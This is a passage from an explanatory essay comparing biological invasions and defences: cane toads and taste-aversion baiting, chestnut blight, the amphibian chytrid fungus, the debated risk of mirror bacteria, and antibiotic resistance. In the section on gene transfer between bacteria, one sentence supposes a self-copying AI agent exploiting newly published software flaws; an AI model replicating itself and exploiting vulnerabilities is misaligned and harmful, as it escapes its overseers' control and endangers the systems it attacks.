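Animals can also learn, within a single lifetime, to avoid a food that has made them sick. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* found that fish from waters with cane toads learned avoidance better than fish from waters without them. But animals can learn this way only if they survive the first meal, and a large predator's first toad is often fatal.

Conservationists therefore use a non-lethal lesson to teach predators to avoid cane toads. Stephanie O'Donnell, Jonathan Webb and Richard Shine fed captive-raised northern quolls a small dead toad containing a chemical that causes nausea, then released them into toad country along with untrained quolls. In *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator imperilled by a toxic invader* (2010), they report that the trained quolls survived longer than the untrained ones.

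Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, tried this on wild crocodiles as cane toads spread into the Kimberley, in north-western Australia. They removed the heads, poison glands and internal organs from toad carcasses, injected the legs with lithium chloride to cause nausea, and hung the baits over the water for five nights in a row. They set out 2,395 baits across four gorge systems. On the first and last days they also offered chicken necks, to check whether crocodiles that ignored the toads were simply full.

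The crocodiles quickly stopped taking toads but kept taking chicken. Few died at the baited sites, while many died at a nearby site without baits. Local differences may explain part of this result, because there was only one unbaited site. The researchers expected so many deaths that they thought it unethical to leave more crocodiles untrained. Where crocodiles could move in from other waterways, baiting again the next year brought further benefits.

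Training works much faster than evolution, but like the snakes' avoidance, it protects the predators without harming the toads. It also requires people to know where the invasion front is and get baits there before many predators have died. Ward-Fear and colleagues write that the spread of the toads "has continued unabated despite control efforts".

### Most introductions fail

Rabbits and toads are exceptions, and the record as a whole gives more support to the argument for containment. The vast majority of introduced species die out within a few generations, as *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* notes, and most of those that persist have little effect.

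In *The Varying Success of Invaders* (1996), the biologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter describe a "tens rule", under which about one in ten species introduced into the wild establishes a lasting population and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. By this rule, about one in 100 introduced species would become a pest.

The rule badly underestimates how often vertebrates establish themselves and spread. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer's *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (2005) covers freshwater fish, birds and mammals that people had moved between the two continents. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those went on to spread. At those rates, about 250 of every 1,000 introduced species would spread. All such figures are uncertain, and the true failure rate is higher than the recorded one, because failed introductions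 often leave no record.

Some introductions fail because native predators, competitors or diseases defeat the newcomers, and those failures support the argument from ecological defences. Others fail because the climate is wrong, or because there are too few founders to find mates and survive a bad year. After a failure of that kind, another attempt with more founders or in a better season can still succeed, as it did with the myxoma virus.

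Also, a high failure rate per attempt is reassuring only when there are few attempts. If each introduction of a species has a 10% chance of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

### Enemies left behind, and new ones gained

Species that do establish themselves often benefit from enemy release, having left behind the predators, parasites and diseases that limited them at home. A small founding group carries only some of its species' parasites, and many parasites need another host species that the new region lacks.

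Charles Mitchell and Alison Power measured this in 473 plant species that had spread from Europe to the United States (*Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens*, 2003). On average, 84% fewer fungi and 24% fewer viruses infected each species in its new range than in its old one. In *Introduced species and their missing parasites* (2003), Mark Torchin and colleagues found that, across 26 animal species from snails to mammals, introduced populations had about half as many kinds of parasite as native ones.

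The advantage fades as local enemies adapt to the newcomer and its old enemies reach the new range. The argument relies on this ecological defence, which is slow. Mitchell and colleagues later compared 124 European plants in North America in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges* (2010). Plants that had arrived 400 years earlier had only six times as many kinds of pathogen as those that had arrived 40 years earlier.

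Those counts don't measure how much the pathogens harm the plants. Jeffrey Diez and colleagues came closer to measuring that harm in *Negative soil feedbacks accumulate over time for non-native plant species* (2010). They studied twelve introduced plants in New Zealand and found that species that had been in the country longer were harmed more by soil where their own species had grown, probably because harmful organisms had accumulated in it. The response in these studies lagged by decades or centuries, which is long enough for a fast invader to cross a continent.

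In South America, cane toad tadpoles rarely eat the eggs or hatchlings of their own species, according to *A biological invasion reduces rates of cannibalism by Japanese toad tadpoles*, but in Australia they evolved to do so. *Choosy cannibals* suggests that the toads' poison helped cause this change by keeping predators away, which led to crowding that favoured tadpoles that ate their future competitors. The tadpoles find hatchlings by detecting the same poison that deters other predators. Cannibalism may limit the number of toads in a pond, but it has not stopped the invasion from spreading.

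### Whether invaders collapse on their own

Some invaders become very abundant and then crash without anyone intervening. Canadian waterweed choked many British canals and rivers in the nineteenth century before it declined. If such crashes were usual, waiting would be a reasonable policy.

For *Now you see them, now you don't!* (2004), Daniel Simberloff and Leah Gibbons searched published work and asked specialists about population crashes among established introduced species. They found that some crashes were real, but few were well documented, and the cause was often unknown. They concluded that the possibility of a crash does not justify doing nothing.

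David Strayer and colleagues found a reason to distrust many of the reported crashes in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (2017). Researchers often measure a bust as the fall from a population's highest recorded count to a later low one. But even if a population only fluctuates at random around a constant average, its highest count will be unusually high, so later counts will nearly always be lower and can look like a bust. Using simulated data, Strayer and colleagues showed that this measure severely overestimates how common and how deep busts are. They called for long-term studies of representative sets of invaders, because case reports can't reliably show how often busts happen.

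*Frogs in the spotlight* describes surveys on 2,878 nights along a tropical road after cane toads arrived there in 2005. Toad numbers rose sharply for three or four years, fell for the next three, and then began to rise again. Someone who stopped counting in 2012 might have reported that the invasion was collapsing.

### Extinctions and costs

The broadest assessment of the damage is the *Thematic Assessment Report on Invasive Alien Species and their Control* (2023) from IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity. The report counts more than 37,000 species that people have established outside their native ranges, and finds evidence of harm for more than 3,500 of them, a little under one in ten.

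IPBES found that invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions of plants and animals, and were the only cause in 16%. In the other 44%, they acted alongside causes such as habitat loss or hunting, and nobody knows how many of those species would have survived without the invader. The estimated share also depends on the records and methods used. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* cites an older estimate that invaders were at least partly responsible for 40% of modern extinctions.

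The 60% and 16% figures are shares of extinctions, not the share of invaders that cause one. About 90% of the extinctions that IPBES attributes mainly to invaders happened on islands, where native species often have small ranges and little experience of predators. Extinctions are rarer on continents, but a global count leaves out local losses like that of the quolls in Kakadu, because the species survives elsewhere.

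IPBES estimated that biological invasions cost the world more than 423 billion US dollars in 2019. Damage made up 92% of this, and management the rest. Recorded costs had at least quadrupled every decade since 1970, although better record-keeping may explain part of the rise.

The assessment's most encouraging figures are for deliberate eradication. People had made 1,550 attempts on 998 islands, and 88% succeeded. Islands are small enough to search completely, and the sea slows reinvasion. On a continent, a few survivors outside the treated area can repopulate it.

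Western Australia now plans to use dry country as a barrier to cane toads, much as the sea is a barrier around an island. Toads need water to survive the dry season, and on arid cattle stations their only supply may be the troughs and tanks that people maintain. In November 2026, 6PR's *Simple plumbing fix to halt the WA cane toad invasion* (2026) reported that a scheme to stop the toads by modifying water troughs had received its final funding and approval. That was 91 years after the toads came to Queensland, the same interval as between the release of Austin's rabbits and the first myxoma epidemic.

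## Chestnut blight, the amphibian fungus and mirror bacteria

The clearest cases of defences that came too late involve two fungi that people carried out of Asia. Chestnut blight killed almost every mature American chestnut within about fifty years. The amphibian fungus had probably driven dozens of species to extinction before biologists knew it existed. Biologists now also worry about mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made one, and experts disagree about whether natural defences could contain them.

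### Four billion chestnuts

American chestnuts once grew from Maine to Alabama and made up as much as 45% of the forest canopy in some areas. The blight fungus, *Cryphonectria parasitica*, arrived from Asia on infected nursery stock. People first noticed it in 1904 in the Bronx Zoological Park in New York, according to *Comparison of the transcriptomes of American chestnut (Castanea dentata) and Chinese chestnut*. The fungus enters through wounds in the bark and kills the living tissue around the stem, so everything above the wound dies. *Optimizing genomic selection for blight resistance in American chestnut backcross populations* estimates that it had killed about 4.2 billion stems by the 1950s, from coastal Maine to northern Mississippi. New York is about 1,500 kilometres from northern Mississippi, so the fungus averaged roughly 30 kilometres a year, about as fast as the cane toads' front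 in the early 1980s. Pennsylvania set up a commission in 1911 to find and fell infected trees, but closed it two years later while the blight was still spreading.

About 431 million chestnut stems survive as seedlings and as sprouts from the base of old trees, or roughly one for every ten that died. The first myxomatosis epidemics left a similar fraction of rabbits alive, but those survivors could breed within a year. Chestnut stems rarely flower, and they almost never produce viable seed before the blight reaches them again.

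This leaves natural selection little to act on. The fungus rarely kills the roots, but a new sprout has the same genes as the tree it replaces, so resprouting produces no new combinations of genes. A chestnut in a forest may also need fifteen years or more to bear seed, so the whole epidemic lasted about three generations, and in any one place most of the trees died much faster than that. Resistant trees were scarce, and because a chestnut can rarely fertilise itself, a lone survivor seldom leaves offspring. The fungus did not die out as chestnuts became rare, because it can also live on oaks and on dead bark.

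### The virus that helped Europe's chestnuts

Officials first recorded the blight in Europe in 1938, but it was severe there for only about two decades, according to *Testing the efficiency of natural hypovirulence for biological control of chestnut blight*. This is partly because European chestnuts tolerate the fungus somewhat better than American ones do, and partly because a virus, Cryphonectria hypovirus 1, infects the fungus. The virus slows the fungus's growth and makes it produce fewer spores, which gives the tree time to heal. According to *Regional Variability of Chestnut (Castanea sativa) Tolerance Toward Blight Disease*, the virus and the tree's tolerance together prevented the worst of the disease. Nobody planned this defence, although people later spread the virus on purpose.

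The virus is a replicator too, with the fungus as its host. It passes between fungal colonies when their threads fuse, which generally works only if the colonies belong to the same compatibility type. Otherwise the touching cells die, which usually blocks the virus. Every contact can pass on the virus if the whole fungal population belongs to one type, but only about one in ten can if there are ten equally common types that meet at random. Diversity in the fungus therefore lowers the virus's reproduction number, just as immune hosts would.

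Field results fit this. In Portuguese orchards where one type dominated, treatment with virus-carrying strains healed 90% to 94% of the trees' wounds within a year, according to *Hypovirulence-Based Biocontrol*, a 2026 review. In parts of Europe where the virus works well, it often infects more than half of the fungus. But *Genetic and Phenotypic Characterization of Cryphonectria hypovirus 1 from Eurasian Georgia* found the virus in 20% to 30% of the fungus at three locations in Georgia, in much less at most others, and not at all in the east of the country. The protection may not be permanent. At Buje, in Croatia, researchers recently found no virus-carrying strains, although earlier studies had found some.

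Researchers have also released the virus in Virginia, Wisconsin and Maryland, as *Transmission of Cryphonectria Hypovirus 1 (CHV1) to Cryphonectria radicalis* notes, but it has not brought back the American forests. In much of the eastern United States the fungus has many compatibility types. American chestnuts are also so susceptible that a stem may die before the virus reaches the fungus on it. The virus cuts the fungus's spore production, which helps the tree but also slows the virus's own spread, so strains without it tend to reach fresh bark first.

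### Breeding and engineering a resistant tree

Asian chestnuts evolved with the fungus and resist it, so American breeders began crossing them with American chestnuts in the 1920s. The first hybrids could not compete with other trees in a natural forest. Later breeders crossed hybrids back to American chestnuts over several generations, keeping the most resistant offspring each time. They hoped to produce a tree that was almost wholly American but had the Asian genes for resistance.

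This works well if resistance depends on a few genes. A hybrid with one Asian copy of each of three separately inherited resistance genes passes all three to one in eight of its offspring with an American chestnut. With ten such genes, only about one in a thousand offspring inherits them all. *Optimizing genomic selection* found that trees with more American ancestry tended to be less resistant, which implies that resistance depends on many genes. The rabbits' resistance to myxoma also depended on many genes, but millions of rabbits bred every year and the population already carried a large share of the favourable variants.

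Researchers at the State University of New York tried to produce resistant trees faster through genetic engineering. They gave American chestnuts a wheat gene for an enzyme that breaks down oxalic acid, which the fungus uses to kill bark. In December 2023 the American Chestnut Foundation, a major supporter of the project, withdrew. It reported that many of the trees had grown and survived poorly, and that trials had used the wrong line of trees because of a mix-up. The university continued the project. By 2026, 122 years after the blight appeared in the Bronx, neither breeding nor engineering had restored the chestnut to its forests.

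### The amphibian fungus and its disputed toll

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin through which amphibians absorb water and salts, and a severe infection can stop the heart. The fungus can destroy a population quickly. *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction* reports that more than 85% of the mountain chickens, a species of large frog, on the Caribbean island of Dominica died in under eighteen months. At that rate, the population halved every six or seven months.

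Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, made the first global count of species harmed by chytrid disease. They combined published studies, the international list of threatened species and the judgement of amphibian experts. They found that the disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5% of all described amphibians. Of these, 90 were presumed extinct in the wild and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. Almost all of the declines came from this one species of fungus, and one came from a relative that attacks salamanders. Declines peaked in the 1980s, but biologists did not discover the main fungus until 1998, so work on a defence against it could only start more than a decade after the worst of the losses.

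Scheele and colleagues found early signs of recovery in only 60 species, usually a small increase in individual populations, while 197 were still declining. Other things being equal, a species that had lost more than 90% of its numbers had less than a one-in-ten chance of recovering.

Lambert, Womack and a dozen other biologists (2020) objected that most of the 501 attributions lacked sufficient evidence. Scheele and colleagues had graded the evidence for each species, from expert opinion alone (about 12% of species) to robust surveys before and after the decline (about 5%). When the critics tried to reproduce the grades from the published data table, they got a different grade for more than half of the species, and many fell from "multiple lines of evidence" to expert opinion alone. About a fifth of the table's relevant cells were blank or unclear. For 21 species, the only reference was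 a survey of expert opinion.

Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) replied in *Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”* that the critics had treated four columns of the table as all the evidence. The grades also drew on 454 references and on experts' knowledge of particular species and places. They pointed out that the critics' method cast doubt even on some of the best-documented collapses, such as those of salamanders in northern Europe. They also defended using studies from before 1998 that had suggested other causes. For example, a 1989 study noted that Australia's corroboree frogs had declined during a drought, but later research showed that chytrid disease was involved.

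The critics are right that outsiders should be able to reproduce such grades, and the figure of 501 is less certain than it looks. But both sides agree that the fungus has greatly harmed amphibians, so whatever the exact number is, defences do not always come in time.

Jack Boyette and colleagues tested more than 370 museum specimens of frogs from Boracéia, a research station in Brazil's Atlantic Forest where frogs died off between 1979 and 1982. Penn State's *Ecological cold case* (2026) reports that none of the specimens from before 1979 carried the fungus, but more than half of those from the 1980s did. Some scientists had blamed the weather for the losses. It may have contributed, but the fungus evidently arrived at about the time the frogs disappeared.

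### Frogs that came back in Panama

The best evidence for a late defence comes from three sites in Panama, which the fungus struck in 2004, 2006 and 2007. Voyles, Woodhams and colleagues (*Shifts in disease dynamics in a tropical amphibian assemblage*, 2018) looked for twelve streamside species that had nearly or completely vanished from these sites. Nine were recovering within about a decade.

To find out whether the fungus had become milder, as myxoma virus did at first, the researchers compared frozen samples from 2004 with samples from 2012 and 2013. The old and new samples grew equally fast and disabled immune cells equally well. Every captive harlequin frog the researchers infected died within 48 days, whichever sample it had received.

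So the frogs had probably changed. Skin secretions from wild frogs of six species slowed the fungus more, on average, than secretions collected before the epidemic. Secretions from wild harlequin frogs also worked better than those from captive ones that had never been exposed to the fungus, but this is weaker evidence because captivity may itself affect the skin. *When Defenses Fail* found that secretions from captive-bred golden frogs, which are close relatives, made the fungus grow faster. The genetic evidence is also unclear. *Genomic Signatures of Endemic Pathogen Exposure in a Declining Amphibian* cites a comparison of Panamanian harlequin frogs from before and after the epidemic, which found no clear shift in the genes most likely to give resistance but did find some other candidate genes.

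The recovery is also partial. The nine species make up only about a fifth of those that declined at El Copé, the first of the three sites. UC Santa Barbara's *What Doesn't Kill You* reports that El Copé had 74 amphibian species before the fungus arrived and has about 32 now. Gratwicke (2026), in *Hope Returns to Panama's Forests*, reports that surveys in 2022 and 2024, using microphones and searches on foot, found four species that had been missing from central Panama's mountain forests. Frogs are more numerous than in 2006 but still scarcer than before the epidemic, and about 21% of the amphibians tested carried the fungus.

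Some species show no sign of a defence. Researchers infected harlequin toads in a captive-breeding programme in Panama with the fungus, cleared it with a drug, and infected them again 90 days later, hoping the first infection would work like a vaccine. All of them died, and they died faster than toads infected for the first time, according to the Panama Amphibian Rescue and Conservation Project's *Prior exposure to chytrid fungus does not protect harlequin toads* (2026). The first infection had weakened their immune systems.

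### When hosts fail to adapt in time

Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a shrinking population becomes resistant quickly enough to start growing again. It depends largely on how many individuals are resistant at the start. Suppose a disease cuts the number of susceptible frogs in a population by 90% each generation, while resistant frogs double in number and always pass on their resistance. The table shows the total number of frogs if either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 is resistant when the disease arrives.

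| Generation | 1 in 100 resistant at the start | 1 in 10,000 resistant at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,190 | about 1,000 |
| 2 | 499 | 104 |
| 3 | 810 | 18 |
| 4 | about 1,600 | 17 |
| 5 | about 3,200 | 32 |

Both populations recover in theory, but a single dry season could wipe out the second when it is down to 17 frogs. Real resistance is also only partly inherited. *Evolutionary rescue in a host–pathogen system results in coexistence not clearance* cites a study of toads in which inherited differences accounted for about 22% of the variation in how much fungus the toads carried.

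A population with longer generations stays dangerously small for longer. If the frogs in the second column breed at one year old, their population is below twenty for about two years. If they took fifteen years to breed, as a forest chestnut may, it would be below twenty for about thirty years. Scheele and colleagues found that large-bodied amphibians, which usually mature late, declined more severely and were less likely to recover. Within one species, the midwife toad, the skin's defensive chemicals mature at different ages in different populations. *Early maturation of host antimicrobial peptide defences is associated with host–pathogen coexistence* found stable numbers where these defences were ready by the time tadpoles turned into toads, and epidemics where many young toads still lacked them.

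Past exposure to a pathogen also helps hosts resist it. Scheele and colleagues found no reported amphibian declines in Asia, where the chytrid fungus probably originated, although biologists know less about amphibian populations there. Chestnuts show the same pattern, since Asia has species that resist the blight, while American species had no earlier exposure to it.

A host that becomes rare sometimes outlasts its pathogen, because the pathogen runs out of hosts. This protection disappears if a second species acts as a reservoir, carrying the pathogen without suffering much. The rare host then keeps catching the disease, however few remain. At Boracéia, the species that never declined were heavily infected, while researchers detected no infection in those that declined most, probably because infected frogs died before anyone could collect them. The tolerant species may have kept the fungus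 circulating while the others vanished.

Even so, most of the species at Boracéia seem to have recovered. Researchers who returned between 2022 and 2024 found 12 of the 17, and the infection patterns suggest that the species that had declined evolved tolerance. In California, biologists have helped such a defence spread by moving resistant yellow-legged frogs from recovering populations to lakes that had lost theirs. *Reintroduction of resistant frogs facilitates landscape-scale recovery* covers 15 years of this work and reports that new populations could become established despite the fungus. *Recovered frog populations coexist with endemic Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis despite load‐dependent mortality* reports that the fungus usually stays and can still kill the most heavily infected frogs in recovered populations.

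### The argument about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Enzymes, viruses and immune systems recognise molecules by their shape, so they might not recognise those of a mirror bacterium.

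Some people once found this reassuring. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the writer Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church, in their book *Regenesis*, saw mirror life as something that could be kept separate from the rest of nature. But as early as 1992, a letter to *Science* warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack" from normal life (quoted in Smith 2025, *Opening remarks*).

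Kate Adamala and colleagues developed this warning in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) and a long technical report. Predators, viruses and rival microbes limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria, and immune systems keep them out of animals and plants. All of these defences depend to some degree on recognising or digesting molecules of the usual handedness. IFLScience's *Synthetically made mirror bacteria could pose a huge risk to multicellular life* quotes the report's conclusion that mirror bacteria "could broadly evade many immune defenses of humans, animals, and plants". If so, they might cause lethal infections in many species at once and persist in soil and water between infections.

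Lack of food is the most obvious ecological obstacle to mirror bacteria. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them, and ordinary bacteria would compete for the rest. But according to the report, some nutrients have no handedness, and mirror bacteria would grow on these as fast as ordinary bacteria do. Slower growth might also be enough, because a population's size depends on its death rate too. Suppose ordinary bacteria could double every day but predators and viruses kill them just as quickly, so their numbers stay level. A population of mirror bacteria that grew at a tenth of that rate, with nothing killing it, would double every ten days.

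That reply works only if deaths are rare and enough food is left over. Competition for food does not depend on recognising a rival, so ordinary bacteria could hold mirror bacteria back without any new defence. Bacteria also die from drying out, heat and starvation, whatever their handedness. Predation, warfare between microbes and immune responses limit bacteria too, but scientists still need to measure how much these limits depend on handedness, according to *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to the subject.

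Immune systems may also be able to detect mirror bacteria to some extent. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that some ordinary bacteria have mirror-form amino acids in their outer coats and that animals can make antibodies against them. But it says another important part of the immune response would probably fail, because the body could not cut mirror proteins into the pieces it needs to recognise them. It concludes that mammals would have some defence, but not a reliable one.

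Defences might also evolve. Microbes that eat bacteria can adapt quickly because they have short generations and enormous populations, and any that evolved the ability to digest mirror cells would have a large supply of food to themselves. Trees and large animals would adapt much more slowly. No species would have encountered mirror bacteria before, so none could get resistance from a relative, as American chestnuts can from Asian chestnuts. Mirror bacteria living in soil or water would also survive when a host became rare. Adaptation among microbes might therefore eventually limit mirror bacteria, but come too late for many plants and animals.

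Scientists cannot settle the matter by releasing mirror bacteria. By 2026 the dispute was mainly about the size of the risk. Few people defend making the bacteria, and the synthetic biologist John Glass says nearly everyone agrees it would be a very bad idea (quoted in Ireland, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026). According to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026), the World Health Organization explained in February 2026 why mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm.

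At a workshop summarised in the US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), experts disagreed more about how well anyone can judge the danger. One speaker called for research to narrow the gap between experts' risk assessments, and another thought it too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (July 2026) proposes acting before the uncertainty is resolved, because the harm could be irreversible. Several American funders have already said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

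## Bacteria and antibiotics

Here the bacteria are the replicators and people are the hosts. Antibiotics, which people designed or borrowed from microbes, are the counter-adaptation, and resistance is how the bacteria get round them. In the myxoma case, resistance was the hosts' defence and saved the rabbits from the virus.

Bacteria have evolved resistance to one drug after another, which is excellent evidence that living populations adapt to almost any new threat. But it also counts against expecting containment, because containment depends on the hosts keeping up, and bacteria evolve faster than people. A bacterium that divides every half hour goes through more than 17,000 generations in a year, while a human generation takes about 25 years. People can keep up only by developing drugs, running clean hospitals and controlling how they use antibiotics.

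### How resistance arises and moves

Bacteria make occasional errors when they copy their DNA, and a few of these mutations protect against a drug. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million carries such a mutation. An infection of ten billion bacteria then contains about a hundred resistant ones before the patient takes the first pill. The drug kills the others, and if the survivors double every hour, they can rebuild the population in just over a day. But the patient's immune system often kills them first.

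Doctors can make resistance much less likely by giving two drugs at once. If one bacterium in 100 million has a mutation that resists the first drug, one in 100 million has a different mutation that resists the second, and the two arise independently, the chance that any of the ten billion bacteria has both is about one in a million. This is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs together.

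That calculation assumes that each lineage of bacteria must evolve its own resistance, but bacteria can also acquire resistance genes from one another, even across species. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *2019 AR Threats Report* describes three routes. One bacterium can connect to another and pass it a plasmid, a small circle of DNA. A virus that infects bacteria can carry a gene from one to the next, and bacteria can pick up DNA that their neighbours have released. One plasmid may hold resistance genes against several drugs, so a single transfer can make bacteria resistant to a combination of drugs. Gene transfer lets one lineage use what another evolved, much as a self-copying AI agent might use newly published information about software flaws.

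The gene *mcr-1* protects bacteria against colistin, an old antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and nerves. Doctors had returned to colistin because some infections resisted almost everything else, while farmers in many countries were mixing it into animal feed. In 2015 a Chinese team reported *mcr-1* on a plasmid in bacteria from pigs, meat and hospital patients. Within a few years researchers had found the gene in more than 50 countries, according to *mcr‐Mediated Colistin Resistance in Escherichia coli*. *Mobile Genetic Elements as Central Drivers of Antimicrobial Resistance* reports that very similar plasmids were found in people, livestock and food, which suggests that the gene moved between bacteria rather than spreading with a single successful strain.

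The gene probably spread more slowly than those dates suggest. *Carriage and Transmission of mcr-1 in Salmonella Typhimurium*, a study of patients in southern China, found the gene in bacteria collected in 2012, three years before anyone described it. As with the amphibian fungus, it began spreading well before a response was possible.

### Resistance genes older than medicine

Almost all antibiotics derive from substances that microbes make, and a microbe that makes an antibiotic usually carries a gene that protects it from its own product. Resistance is therefore very old. *Revealing antibiotic resistance's ancient roots* dates the origin of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin and related drugs, to more than two billion years ago. *The multifaceted roles of antibiotics and antibiotic resistance in nature* reports that DNA from 30,000-year-old permafrost contained genes for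 resistance to three groups of antibiotics.

Some of these old genes also work against new drugs. *Functional Characterization of Bacteria Isolated from Ancient Arctic Soil* describes eight resistance genes from bacteria in Canadian permafrost at least 5,000 years old. All eight gave enough resistance to matter in a patient, and four protected against amikacin, a partly synthetic antibiotic that no microbe produces.

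Bacteria thus had useful variation before antibiotics entered medicine, as the rabbits did before myxoma arrived, and bacteria could also share theirs between species. They are weaker evidence that populations can adapt to anything, because most antibiotics were not new to them when medicine began using them.

### Evolution on a giant plate

In a laboratory, bacteria can become extremely resistant to antibiotics in less than two weeks. Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016, *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*) filmed this on a 120 by 60 centimetre plate. They divided the plate into bands of jelly, with more antibiotic in each band towards the middle, and put *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, in the drug-free bands at the ends.

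In the trimethoprim experiment, successive bands containing the drug held 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 times the dose that stops ordinary *E. coli* from growing. In the ciprofloxacin experiment, the bands went from 20 to 20,000 times that dose. The bacteria spread until they reached a dose they could not survive, and stopped there until a mutant appeared that could survive it. Its descendants then spread across the new band to the next boundary.

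The bacteria reached the strongest trimethoprim in ten days and the strongest ciprofloxacin in twelve. Those from the middle of the plate could tolerate about 10,000 times as much trimethoprim as their ancestors, or 100,000 times as much ciprofloxacin.

The bacteria needed intermediate doses to reach the strongest drug. When Baym and colleagues put a drug-free band directly beside a very strong one, a few partly resistant mutants appeared where the drug had seeped over the boundary, but no lineage got across. Adding a band of moderate strength between them let the bacteria through, unless that band was itself too strong. This fits the warning from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that incomplete control selects for whatever can evade it. It also suggests that a defence can hold if it works at full strength everywhere from the start, which is difficult to arrange outside a laboratory.

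Some of the most resistant bacteria arose behind the front and could not get past their relatives, which had already used up the food. When the researchers moved several of these trapped mutants ahead of the front, the mutants grew where the bacteria at the front could not.

Baym and colleagues did not mean the plate to imitate a patient. It has no immune system, which makes resistance look easier to evolve than it is in the body. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, which repeated the experiment on a smaller plate, notes that the plate also leaves out gene transfer. That omission makes resistance look harder to evolve. The levels of resistance reached are realistic for at least one drug. In *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, *E. coli* became more than 400 times as resistant to ampicillin,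 a level similar to that of resistant strains from patients.

### New drugs against new resistance

Outside the laboratory, resistance takes from months to decades to appear. Most of the dates below come from the CDC's *About Antibiotic Resistance*. Those for penicillin and vancomycin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* come from *Evolution and Emergence of Antibiotic Resistance in Given Ecosystems*, and those for vancomycin-resistant enterococci come from *Advancements in alternative approaches to address antimicrobial resistance in bacterial pneumonia*.

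| Antibiotic | Released | Resistant bacterium | First reported | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 1941 | *Staphylococcus aureus* | 1942 | 1 |
| Vancomycin | 1958 | Enterococci | 1988 | 30 |
| Vancomycin | 1958 | *Staphylococcus aureus* | 2002 | 44 |
| Methicillin | 1960 | *Staphylococcus aureus* | 1960 | 0 |
| Azithromycin | 1980 | Gonorrhoea | 2011 | 31 |
| Cefotaxime | 1980 | *E. coli* | 1983 | 3 |
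| Imipenem | 1985 | *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 1996 | 11 |
| Ciprofloxacin | 1987 | Gonorrhoea | 2007 | 20 |
| Daptomycin | 2003 | *Staphylococcus aureus* | 2004 | 1 |
| Ceftazidime-avibactam | 2015 | *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 2015 | 0 |

The dates in tables like this are less certain than they look. Witzany, Bonhoeffer and Rolff (2020), in *Is antimicrobial resistance evolution accelerating?*, tried to trace the widely quoted dates for antibiotics to their original papers and could not verify many of them. Sources also disagree on when resistance to tetracycline, which dates from 1945, first appeared. One review gives 1948 and another 1953. Witzany and colleagues conclude that the available data cannot support the claim that resistance arrives sooner for newer drugs. The dates seem to show this pattern, but better surveillance alone could produce it.

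A drug can also keep working after resistance to it is first reported. The United States found only 14 cases of vancomycin-resistant *S. aureus* between 2002 and 2019, and no case in which it passed between patients. By contrast, *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* notes that in 1940, before most patients could get penicillin, scientists had already found a bacterial enzyme that destroys it.

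Developing a replacement takes much longer than many of the intervals in the table, half of which are three years or less. *Antibacterial agents in preclinical development* covers 252 potential drugs that had not yet reached trials in people, and in its optimistic scenario the first two to five would become available in about ten years. Software companies can issue a patch far faster, so the ten-year delay applies to medicine and not to defences in general.

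Drug developers can start work before resistance appears, so the rate at which new drugs arrive matters more than the time each one takes. Between July 2017 and February 2025, regulators approved 17 new drugs against the bacteria that most concern the World Health Organization (WHO), or a little over two a year. Only two belonged to a new chemical class, according to WHO's *Antimicrobial resistance*. New classes matter because bacteria that resist one drug can also resist its chemical relatives, which is called cross-resistance.

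The supply of new antibacterial agents is shrinking. WHO's *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025) counted 90 products in human trials or under regulatory review in February 2025, down from 97 in 2023. Over about fourteen months, regulators approved four products and developers abandoned ten. WHO regarded only 15 of the 90 as potentially innovative, and for ten of those it lacked the data to rule out cross-resistance. Only five of the 15 work against bacteria in WHO's most urgent category. Another 232 projects are at an earlier stage, but 90% of the companies involved have fewer than 50 employees.

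### Deaths from resistant infections

The newest global estimates, from *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024), are that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to resistance and 4.71 million were associated with it.

Attributable deaths are those that would not have happened if drugs could have treated every resistant infection. Associated deaths are those that would not have happened if the patients had never had the infection. If 40 people die of resistant infections, and 30 of them would have died even if the bacteria had been susceptible to drugs, then all 40 deaths are associated with resistance but only 10 are attributable to it.

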